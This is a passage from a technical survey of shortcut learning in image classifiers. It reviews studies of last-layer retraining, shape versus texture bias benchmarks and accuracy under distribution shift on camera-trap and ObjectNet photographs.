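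Retraining the last layer doesn't always help this much. On satellite photographs of 62 types of land use, the best network with a retrained last layer reached only 50.6% accuracy in its worst region. Another task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, where most of the positive images showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Retraining often brought no improvement on this task. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layer already weighted the features correctly.

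Reliance on texture is also hard to correct by retraining only the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this using images with altered textures, the share of answers matching shape, among those that matched either shape or texture, rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%.

Even when retraining works, it shows only that a weighted sum of the embedding can separate the two types of bird. That sum might depend on webbed feet or on white feathers. The Waterbirds dataset separates the bird from its background, but not the bird's plumage, build and species from each other. Worst-group accuracy is therefore evidence about whether a network uses the bird or the background, but not about whether it would recognize an unusual water bird or how it would classify a land bird that looks like a water bird.

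### Where in the network the shortcut arises

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether the shortcut is located in the last layer, as one might expect if refitting that layer fixes most of the errors. They divided each network into six blocks, with the final layer as the sixth. They trained some blocks on skewed images and others on clean ones, in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. The blocks trained at the same time so that each could adapt to its neighbours.

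Let E(a, b) be the error on clean test images when the earlier blocks train on data a and the later blocks on data b, with C for clean and S for skewed. The researchers measure two effects of the earlier blocks:

- Spurious feature encoding is E(S, S) − E(C, S). The later blocks train on skewed images in both cases, so the difference measures how much the earlier blocks encourage them to use the shortcut.
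- Core feature forgetting is E(S, C) − E(C, C). The later blocks train on clean images, so the difference measures what they can't make up for after skewed training has degraded the earlier blocks.

The researchers applied this to four architectures and three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and small photographs with a digit blended into the corner as a watermark. No single block accounted for the whole effect. On the watermarked photographs, skewed training in only one block caused at most about 10% of the damage caused by skewed training of the whole network, and clean training in only one block prevented up to 76% of that damage. In general, the earlier blocks contributed more to encoding the spurious feature and the later ones to forgetting the core feature. Where the encoding took place also depended on the cue, since networks encoded the watermark fairly early, but on CelebA about 60%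 of the encoding of gender took place in the block before the last layer.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is spread through the network, but their own figures are mostly consistent with the last-layer result. The table shows the errors for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds when 127 of every 128 training images were given the matching background. The two middle values are calculated from the shares of the damage that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

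| Earlier blocks trained on | Last layer trained on | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Clean images | 2.1% |
| Clean images | Skewed images | about 2.2% |
| Skewed images | Clean images | about 7.4% |
| Skewed images | Skewed images | 18.2% |

Training only the last layer on clean data removes about two thirds of the added error, and between 67% and 88% across all the architectures and collections, much as one would expect from Kirichenko and colleagues. But training only the last layer on skewed data does almost no harm on Waterbirds. The shortcut needs both earlier layers that make the background easy to use and a last layer that uses it, so training either part on clean data prevents most of the errors. The remaining third of the added error comes from damage to the features themselves, which a new last layer can't repair.

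In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) raise a different doubt about late repairs. They run an image and a copy without some cue through the same trained network. At each layer, they replace the original's activations at the cue's location with the copy's and measure how much of the cue's effect on the answer this removes. The replacement removes much of the effect in earlier layers but little in later ones, after the cue's influence has spread to other locations. A correction near the end may therefore change the answer without removing the influence. Still, a last layer that weights the right combination of activations can distinguish two cues that share a location in the image or the network, and the results on Waterbirds suggest that bird and background can often be distinguished this way.

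### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but a photograph can contain several, such as grass, a fence and a watermark in a photograph of a cow. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background, beside a city or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither does in 0.25%.

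Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects that last 0.25%, so the researchers also measure how far accuracy drops when the background alone, the second object alone, or both are unusual. They report that many methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other, which they compare to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole.

They found a natural case in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test photographs, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. A network trained on images with altered textures, to stop it relying on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. The larger gain fits the arcade comparison, but ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the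 12-point difference amounts to six photographs. The same network also lost less accuracy overall, 17.3 points compared with the ResNet-50's 26.7, although it started from a lower level.

Later work has tried to explain when this happens. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a training method for transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut beside a strong one may make a network rely less on the strong one, but leaves their interaction as an open question. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives an exact rule for a simple linear classifier. A cue that is right with frequency u in training has strength log(u/(1 − u)). When a test image's core cue is right, the classifier labels the image correctly if the cues that point to the correct label have a greater total strength than those that don't. Editing the training images to make a shortcut random reduces its strength to zero.

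Suppose the photographs of cows and camels in the earlier example also have a watermark that, like the background, matches the animal 95% of the time. The table gives the totals for a cow on sand.

| Watermark on the test image | Watermark in training | Body right in 92% | Body right in 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches cow | Left as it was | 2.44 | 3.89 |
| Matches cow | Made random | −0.50 | 0.95 |
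| Matches camel | Left as it was | −3.45 | −2.00 |
| Matches camel | Made random | −0.50 | 0.95 |

With the weaker body cue, removing the watermark shortcut makes the classifier misclassify cows it used to classify correctly, because the watermark had been cancelling out the effect of the sand. The same edit causes no new errors with the stronger body cue, and it corrects the classification of the cow with the camel watermark. Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

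The weight on the background is the same before and after the edit. A larger drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier relies on backgrounds more, since it may only have lost another cue that happened to help. Alavi reports that deep networks also show the predicted pattern of gains and losses, but the exact rule holds only for the linear model and only when every training image is edited. In simulations with only half the images edited, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

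The edits also have to leave the animal intact. With the stronger body cue and a random watermark, Alavi's formula gives a maximum tolerable error rate of (0.98 − 0.95)/(2 × 0.98 − 1), or about 3%. If the editing program makes more than that share of cows look like camels while keeping the label "cow", and makes the same mistake with camels, the classifier again fails on cows on sand.

Like the theories of shortcut learning, these tests need a list of features in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and don't establish that it uses meaningful features instead. People who draw up such a list are also unlikely to include features they can't see.

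### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can often make a network mislabel it. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used such images as training data. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog until a trained network labelled it "cat", then use "cat" as its training label. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, but a new network trained on it labelled many unaltered photographs correctly.

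The classifier could not have learned this from the visible animals, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and indicate the correct categories there. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They are highly predictive, but small changes to the image destroy them and people can't make sense of them.

One reading is that these patterns are real regularities that people miss. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that they are more than noise from one training set, since they help to label new images. People may fail to recognise them because their eyesight is too coarse, or because they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. He also describes an experiment in which people could guess the labels computers would give to most of a set of adversarial images,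 so at least some such images contain something that people can pick up.

The other reading is that the patterns are artefacts, meaning by-products of how cameras, image processing or the networks themselves work. Buckner calls for a theory of such artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. Any explanation based on how networks work must explain why the second network succeeds on normal photographs.

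Predictive accuracy alone can't show whether a feature is a shortcut or a core feature, because an artefact can be predictive too. If most of the cats in a collection were photographed with one type of phone, traces of that phone's image processing would help to identify cats in new photographs from the same source. Those traces would be a shortcut, since they would fail with another phone. A fine pattern in cats' fur that appears with any camera would be a core feature, even if people couldn't see it. Ilyas and colleagues' result on normal photographs could come from either kind of feature, and telling them apart would require photographs of the same animals taken with different cameras.

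## Tests that set shape against texture

The Waterbirds dataset does not show which property of a bird a network uses. Since 2018, researchers have mostly compared two candidates, shape and texture. Shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. Texture is its surface pattern, such as that of fur or knitted wool, which looks much the same from one patch to the next.

Most of the networks in these tests are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the ResNets. In a CNN, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position. Units in early layers therefore respond to small details such as edges, while those in later layers cover more of the image. Many researchers used to assume that the later layers combined these details into the shapes of whole objects.

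### How the texture claim arose

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with surfaces taken from other objects. One picture showed a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and another showed a camel with the coat of a zebra. They tested VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, on these pictures. Its top guess matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. It gave the texture category a higher probability than the shape category in 23 pictures, and a lower one in 17.

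Forty coin tosses would often give a split as uneven as 23 to 17. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the same group later summarised the result as classification by texture, which is more than these counts support. The difference between animals and artefacts was much larger. The shape category had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals.

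In further experiments, the networks failed on glass figurines and outline drawings but recognised some plain black silhouettes. The last experiment altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When the researchers scrambled the parts of each object, people's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers kept the overall shape but made small changes to the contour, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks used short stretches of contour but not the shape of the whole object.

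In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image and can't learn how distant patches are arranged. A BagNet using 9-by-9-pixel patches of images 224 pixels wide had the correct ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. One using 33-by-33-pixel patches reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Wichmann and Geirhos add that BagNets make errors similar to those of several standard networks. Local patches are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet images, but a 33-by-33-pixel patch may contain an eye or part of a wheel as well as a texture.

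### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, designed the test that most later work uses or criticises. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The texture picture for an animal usually showed a patch of its skin or fur, while the one for a category such as bottles showed many bottles side by side. All four networks they planned to test had classified every picture correctly.

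They then combined the pictures by style transfer, in which a program adjusts an image until a trained network's responses match one picture in content and another in surface statistics. One of the resulting images is the cat with elephant skin that a network labelled "elephant". They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, or 1,280 in all. The two categories conflicted in 1,200 of these images and were the same in the other 80.

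The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network labels 1,000 such images and gives the shape category for 120, the texture category for 480 and some other category for 400. Its shape bias is 120/(120 + 480), or 20%. The 400 other answers don't count, so a network with 12 shape answers, 48 texture answers and 940 others would also have a shape bias of 20%.

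Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people, asked to ignore the shapes and choose by texture, still chose the shape category quite often.

The participants' instructions stated that there was no right or wrong answer. A cat with elephant skin is not a real animal, so there is no fact about which kind it is. Answering "elephant" shows a preference for texture, but it isn't an error like calling a mallard in a forest a land bird.

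Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on texture because texture was enough to classify ImageNet. To test this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the overall shapes but made local texture a poor guide to the category. The table shows how often a network's top five guesses included the correct category when it was trained and tested on the same type of image.

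| Network | Largest patch it can use | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are little help in classifying the repainted images, so a network has to combine information over longer distances. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. It also made the network more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, although not to blur. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets of images and then again on ordinary ImageNet raised it to 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the ImageNet images and not from the design of CNNs.

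### What the training procedure contributes

Engineers usually train a network on random crops of photographs. A crop may cover as little as 8% of the photograph and may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used crops from the centre of each photograph instead. The shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

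Distorting the colours of the training images, blurring them and adding noise also raised the shape bias, without any repainted images. All three changes, combined with larger crops and longer training, raised it to 62.2%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 71.1%.

A weakness of the shape bias as a measure is that it can rise even when a network gets little better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues also tried a filter that picks out edges, which raised the shape bias from 19.5% to 24.8%. The share of answers that matched the shape rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while the share that matched the texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. If the texture share had stayed at 48.4%, the shape bias would have risen only to 20.9%, so most of the increase came from the network getting worse at recognising textures.

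Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using labels based on one of the cues. Some of the images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

ImageNet's categories could encourage a reliance on texture, since they include many dog breeds with similar outlines. If the labels were the main cause, training without them should remove the texture bias. Hermann and colleagues trained networks without labels in several ways, such as having them predict how far a photograph had been rotated. Some methods lowered the bias and others raised it, but all the networks still classified images by texture more often than by shape.

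### Removing a cue

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The texture pictures also contain colour and pieces of contour, so an answer that matches the texture category may not depend on texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the image. The icons that people clicked on showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

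Earlier results give some support to the second objection. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. Baker and colleagues also used pictures with texture only on the object, and the preference was slight.

Burgert and colleagues used cue suppression instead, which means weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. They took 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

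- To remove global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second. They then chose a category name from an alphabetical list, which avoids the problem with the icons, or answered that the picture was not clear. A network was counted as right if it gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

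| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

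The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. The same design with a modern training procedure kept 62% without local shape, so the training procedure caused much of the drop. But modern training doesn't always prevent it, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

The choice of photographs may have affected these results. Most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These probably show several cues clearly, so a network can lose one cue and still be right. Losing the texture might do more harm on other photographs, such as those where the animal is partly hidden. But the choice of photographs can't explain why shuffling the pieces did more harm than smoothing the surfaces, because both tests used the same ones. Shuffling also did the most harm to ResNet-50 networks in a separate experiment on five standard collections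 of photographs, including ImageNet.

A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured their strength on 800 ImageNet photographs, with a score of 1 for an unaltered image. The texture score was still 0.52 after smoothing at almost the same setting, but the shape score was only 0.18 after shuffling with the 6 × 6 grid. Because smoothing removed about half of the texture and shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape, the two results are not directly comparable. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

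Even so, shuffling helps test the idea that CNNs work like BagNets. A classifier that only added up evidence from patches smaller than the pieces of the 6 × 6 grid, which are about 37 pixels wide, would lose little except where patches crossed the edges between pieces. The fall to 28% suggests that ResNet-50 also uses larger arrangements, unless the artificial edges caused most of the damage. Shuffling the 75-pixel-wide pieces of the 3 × 3 grid did much less harm. Like the results of Baker and colleagues with scrambled silhouettes, this points to a network that recognises parts of objects but relies less on how they fit together.

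### Why both results can be true

A test with conflicting cues measures which cue wins, while a suppression test measures whether a network can classify images without a given cue. Suppose a network adds up points for each category. In a photograph of a cat, the fur adds 3 points to "cat", the body shape adds 2, and no other category gets more than 1. "Cat" still wins by 2 points to 1 if an experimenter removes the fur, and by 3 to 1 if the experimenter removes the shape instead, so the network loses no accuracy in either suppression test. But if the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2, and a network that always behaves like this has a shape bias of 0%.

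Now suppose the body shape adds only half a point. The shape bias is still 0%, but the network gets the cat wrong without its fur. Of the two tests, only the suppression test can distinguish these networks. Burgert and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that CNNs don't need texture to recognise objects, but they don't refute the claim that CNNs prefer texture when the cues conflict.

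### Whether the architecture is the cause

Hermann and colleagues attributed the texture bias mainly to training. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the bias comes from convolution itself and that more data will not remove it. Units that respond to small patches favour local detail, and pooling, which merges the responses of neighbouring units, discards the exact position of that detail. Kayyam, who works at the chip company BrainChip, calls for new architectures rather than more data.

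His experiment used 28-by-28-pixel images of either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, so shape and texture were both perfect cues in training. When he swapped the fillings, the networks classified the images by their filling. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests gave consistent results.

But Kayyam found the same advantage for texture alone in a simple network without convolution and in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw information from any other, however far away. These results suggest that convolution is not the whole explanation for the bias. The images may have made texture easier to use, because the filling covered the whole object, while a small circle and a small square differ only near their edges. In the experiments on availability described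 earlier, networks relied more on features that covered a larger area.

Kayyam also tested a CNN in which only a few units are active at a time. It relied more on shape despite having the same training data, so architecture can affect how much a network uses shape. The improvement didn't carry over to textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, report another possible effect of architecture. They studied how networks represent textures in their internal layers. Three vision transformers represented them in similar ways, and a CNN did so differently. The transformers were also better at predicting how well people recognise textures. A comparison with only one CNN can't show whether this holds for CNNs in general.

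### A rebuilt benchmark

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the cue-conflict images are part of the problem, because in many of them one cue is hard to see. In one image, for example, a keyboard's shape disappears under elephant skin. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in sample images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

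The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Shape is the most distinctive property in ten of the categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture is in the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral. The images present each cue in as pure a form as possible. Agreement between people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

Kim and colleagues also changed the measure. The cue-conflict test compares only a few of a network's categories, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" isn't on the list. REFINED-BIAS ranks all the categories and scores an image 1/r when the correct category is in place r. If the correct category comes first for one image, second for another and tenth for a third, the average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3, or 0.53. They call this average the sensitivity and calculate it separately for shape and texture.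 The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately also helps explain changes in preference. For example, training on adversarial examples made networks look much more shape-biased in the cue-conflict test, but on REFINED-BIAS it didn't raise their sensitivity to either cue.

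A value of 0.49 means that the network recognises clocks and hourglasses by shape about as well as it recognises strawberries and coral by texture. One cue could still win when the two conflict, and the balance would probably change with different categories. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark gave the results they expected from various training methods. It did so more consistently than the cue-conflict test, but this is weak evidence when researchers disagree about what to expect.

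### Local contours and the whole object

Kayyam also argues in *Position* that networks that seem to rely on shape often rely on fragments of it. For example, a network might recognise a cow by the curve of a horn without registering where the horn is relative to the legs. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which the fragments are useless by themselves.

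Each test item is a pair of images made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. To make each pair, the researchers used a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a description. At each step, the program calculates a correction that would make the image look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces and calculates a correction that would make the new arrangement look more like an elephant. It returns this second correction to the original order, adds it to the first and applies the sum, so that the pieces gradually come to form a different animal in each arrangement.

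The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both images correctly. There are nine categories, so random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give the same answer to both images and score 0%. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a network becomes less sensitive to texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, whose configural shape scores ranged from almost zero to nearly human level. BagNets scored close to chance even though their patches can cross the borders between pieces, so matching edges at the borders isn't enough to score well. Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but had little effect on the configural shape score. The correlation between the two measures across the networks was 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the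 other.

Two vision transformers of the same type had similar accuracy on ImageNet but very different configural shape scores because they were trained differently. The one trained on labelled ImageNet photographs had an accuracy of 76.4% and a shape score of 23.6%. The other, SigLIP, was trained on images paired with text and had an accuracy of 75.0% and a shape score of 77.8%. A transformer that can connect distant patches therefore won't necessarily use their arrangement.

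The researchers also looked for where this happens in DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, which scored 61.1%. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could use only its nearest neighbours, but hardly changed when each could use only more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore depends on connections across longer distances to tell the wolf from the elephant. This is better evidence than a high shape bias that the model uses whole-object shape, although the test has only nine categories and the pictures are computer-made paintings.

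### Models trained on images and text

Vision-language models (VLMs) such as CLIP and SigLIP tend to rely more on shape than older networks do. Wichmann and Geirhos report that in a 2021 comparison of 52 networks, CLIP had a stronger shape bias than earlier networks but a much weaker one than people. In the suppression test, CLIP came closest to people, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy without local shape, while people kept 76.3%.

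Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text explains this, because descriptions direct training towards what an image shows and away from visual detail. But DeiT, a transformer trained without text, kept 73.0% in the same test, and DINOv2, also trained without text, does fairly well on visual anagrams. Kim and colleagues found that both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, were biased towards shape on REFINED-BIAS. These models differ from older ones in the amount of training data as well as in the use of text, so the comparisons can't show that text is the cause.

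The wording of the question could also affect a VLM's answer. A prompt might ask what the object is, or ask the model to go by its outline, so a shape-bias score is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it. In the experiments with people, an instruction to choose by texture didn't remove the preference for shape. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues examined the influence of language on VLMs in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), which Burgert and colleagues cite as evidence that VLMs use shape in a more human-like way.

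### Where texture is the right evidence

Much of this research treats shape as a better cue than texture, partly because people prefer it, as children do when they extend a new name to other objects. But shape is also only a cue about appearance, and a network that recognised whole shapes perfectly could still label a cow-shaped mug "cow". If a network relies on shape, its labels should stay the same under some changes in colour or surface, such as mud on a cow's coat, but this doesn't show that it classifies objects by what kind of thing they are.

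Texture is sometimes better evidence of kind than shape is, as with marble and woven cloth. A zebra and a horse have much the same build, and the stripes distinguish them in a photograph. Diseased tissue may have no characteristic outline.

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests on medical and satellite images, using ResNet-50 networks trained separately on each collection. They rescaled the results so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the accuracy on unaltered images. Removing colour lowered accuracy a lot on most of the medical collections, which included skin lesions, blood cells and tissue samples. The exception was a collection of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing away texture lowered accuracy more on the satellite images than on medical images or ordinary photographs. This makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas, which look like repeating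 patterns from above.

These results show which features the networks use, but not whether those features are tied to the category. For example, the colour of a tissue sample may reflect a disease or the stain that one laboratory uses, and a suppression test gives the same result in both cases.

Networks can also rely on the wrong property of an image in fields where texture is the right evidence. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tissue samples, textiles, types of ground, satellite images, galaxies and computer-generated pictures. They split each image into low-frequency components, which vary slowly across the image and include shading and camera effects, and high-frequency components, which vary quickly and include fine detail such as the weave of a cloth.

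In these fields, networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components. When the researchers removed those components from both the training and the test images, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%, compared with only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The fine detail was therefore better evidence than the shading, but the networks underused it when both were available. This resembles the second cow example, where a network that relies on the background is less accurate even on images like those it was trained on.

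The researchers then added artificial fog, which mainly changes the low-frequency components, to the test images. Accuracy in the texture-based fields fell by up to 70%, and removing the low-frequency components raised it by up to 40%. Slight blurring, which mainly affects fine detail, did little harm to the networks trained on complete images. A network that identified textiles by their weave should have had more trouble with the blur than with the fog.

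## Tests on photographs from new settings and unseen subclasses

Researchers can alter test images by adding fog, planting backgrounds or shuffling pieces. They can also test a classifier on unaltered photographs from a source not used in its training. This introduces a distribution shift, meaning any difference between the training and test images, and accuracy usually falls.

When a classifier scores lower on photographs from a new setting, the lower score alone does not show why. Suppose a cow classifier trained on professional photographs does worse on farmers' snapshots. The snapshots may show different ground, odd angles and more blur. Their labels may also be less reliable, and if one label in ten is wrong, even a perfect classifier would score only 90%. The mix of cattle may have changed too. If the classifier recognises 95% of dairy cows and 50% of Highland cattle, it scores 90.5%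 on a collection where one animal in ten is a Highland and 68% where six in ten are, even though its accuracy on each group is the same.

### Familiar animals at unfamiliar sites

Camera traps make it easier to study changes of setting. Biologists fix each camera in one place, and heat or movement triggers it. The background at each site therefore stays nearly the same, and no photographer chooses the angle or the moment.

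In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 such photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as coyotes, bobcats and birds. They fine-tuned a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, using photographs taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. They tested it on photographs from the odd-numbered days at the same sites, and on photographs from nine other sites. Alternating the days kept the seasons alike. The table shows how often the network named the wrong animal.

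| Input to the network | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping the photographs halved the gap in error rate between familiar and new sites, from 22 percentage points to 11. It should have removed most of the gap if the background had caused all of it. Cropping also more than halved the errors at familiar sites, so the relative increase in errors at new sites was slightly larger for cropped photographs (140%) than for whole ones (115%). The crops still contained some background, and the sites also differed in lighting, camera angle and type of camera, with some cameras using infrared and others a white flash.

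Beery and colleagues checked whether the animals at the new sites were harder to identify. This is probably not the explanation, because the overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of test photographs. But each site had its own mix. A network that recognised a site could improve its guesses there by favouring the site's most common animal, but this wouldn't help elsewhere. The figures are compatible with such a shortcut but don't establish that the networks used it.

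Using more training photographs from the same sites raised accuracy at new sites only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped photographs to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Programs that only had to draw a box around the animal handled new sites better than those that had to name it. When the box-drawing programs could use the whole burst of frames from one trigger, they scored about 85 out of 100 at both familiar and new sites.

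The example of the cow on a beach also comes from this paper. Beery and colleagues gave three photographs to a commercial labelling service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow". Three photographs are too few to measure the problem, but the paper does so with camera-trap images.

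Comparisons across regions are harder to interpret because the animals change as well as the backgrounds. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) lists both unfamiliar backgrounds and species missing from the training photographs among the causes of some catastrophic falls in accuracy in new regions. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model meant to work across regions and uses photographs from the African savanna and the American Southwest. These regions differ in vegetation and wildlife, so a fall in accuracy from one to the other could not be attributed to the background alone.

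### Household objects at unusual angles

In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published *ObjectNet*, a test set designed to break the usual links between objects and their surroundings. Online workers used a phone app to photograph objects such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Its licence forbids tuning models on the photographs. The performance of models that had done well on other tests dropped by 40–45% on ObjectNet.

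Part of this drop comes from the number of objects in each photograph and has little to do with shortcuts. ImageNet photographs usually contain one main object, while ObjectNet photographs often contain several. If a photograph labelled "banana" also shows a kettle, a classifier that outputs "kettle" is marked wrong, even if it would have recognised the banana alone. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave networks only the contents of the boxes.

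Accuracy on the cropped photographs was 10–15% higher than in the original study. When Borji tested both whole and cropped photographs with his own code, the gain was 20–30%, but his scores for whole photographs were lower than the original ones, perhaps because he did not also use altered copies of the test images. For bananas, he reports that accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Cropping removes other objects and the background, and also enlarges the target object, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

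A large accuracy gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet remained even after cropping. Rotation and viewpoint are plausible causes, since cropping changes neither. Borji also found that many of the photographs are hard for people, and that the same ones tend to be hard for networks. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from photographs with too little visible information to identify the object.

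### Accuracy beyond what the standard test predicts

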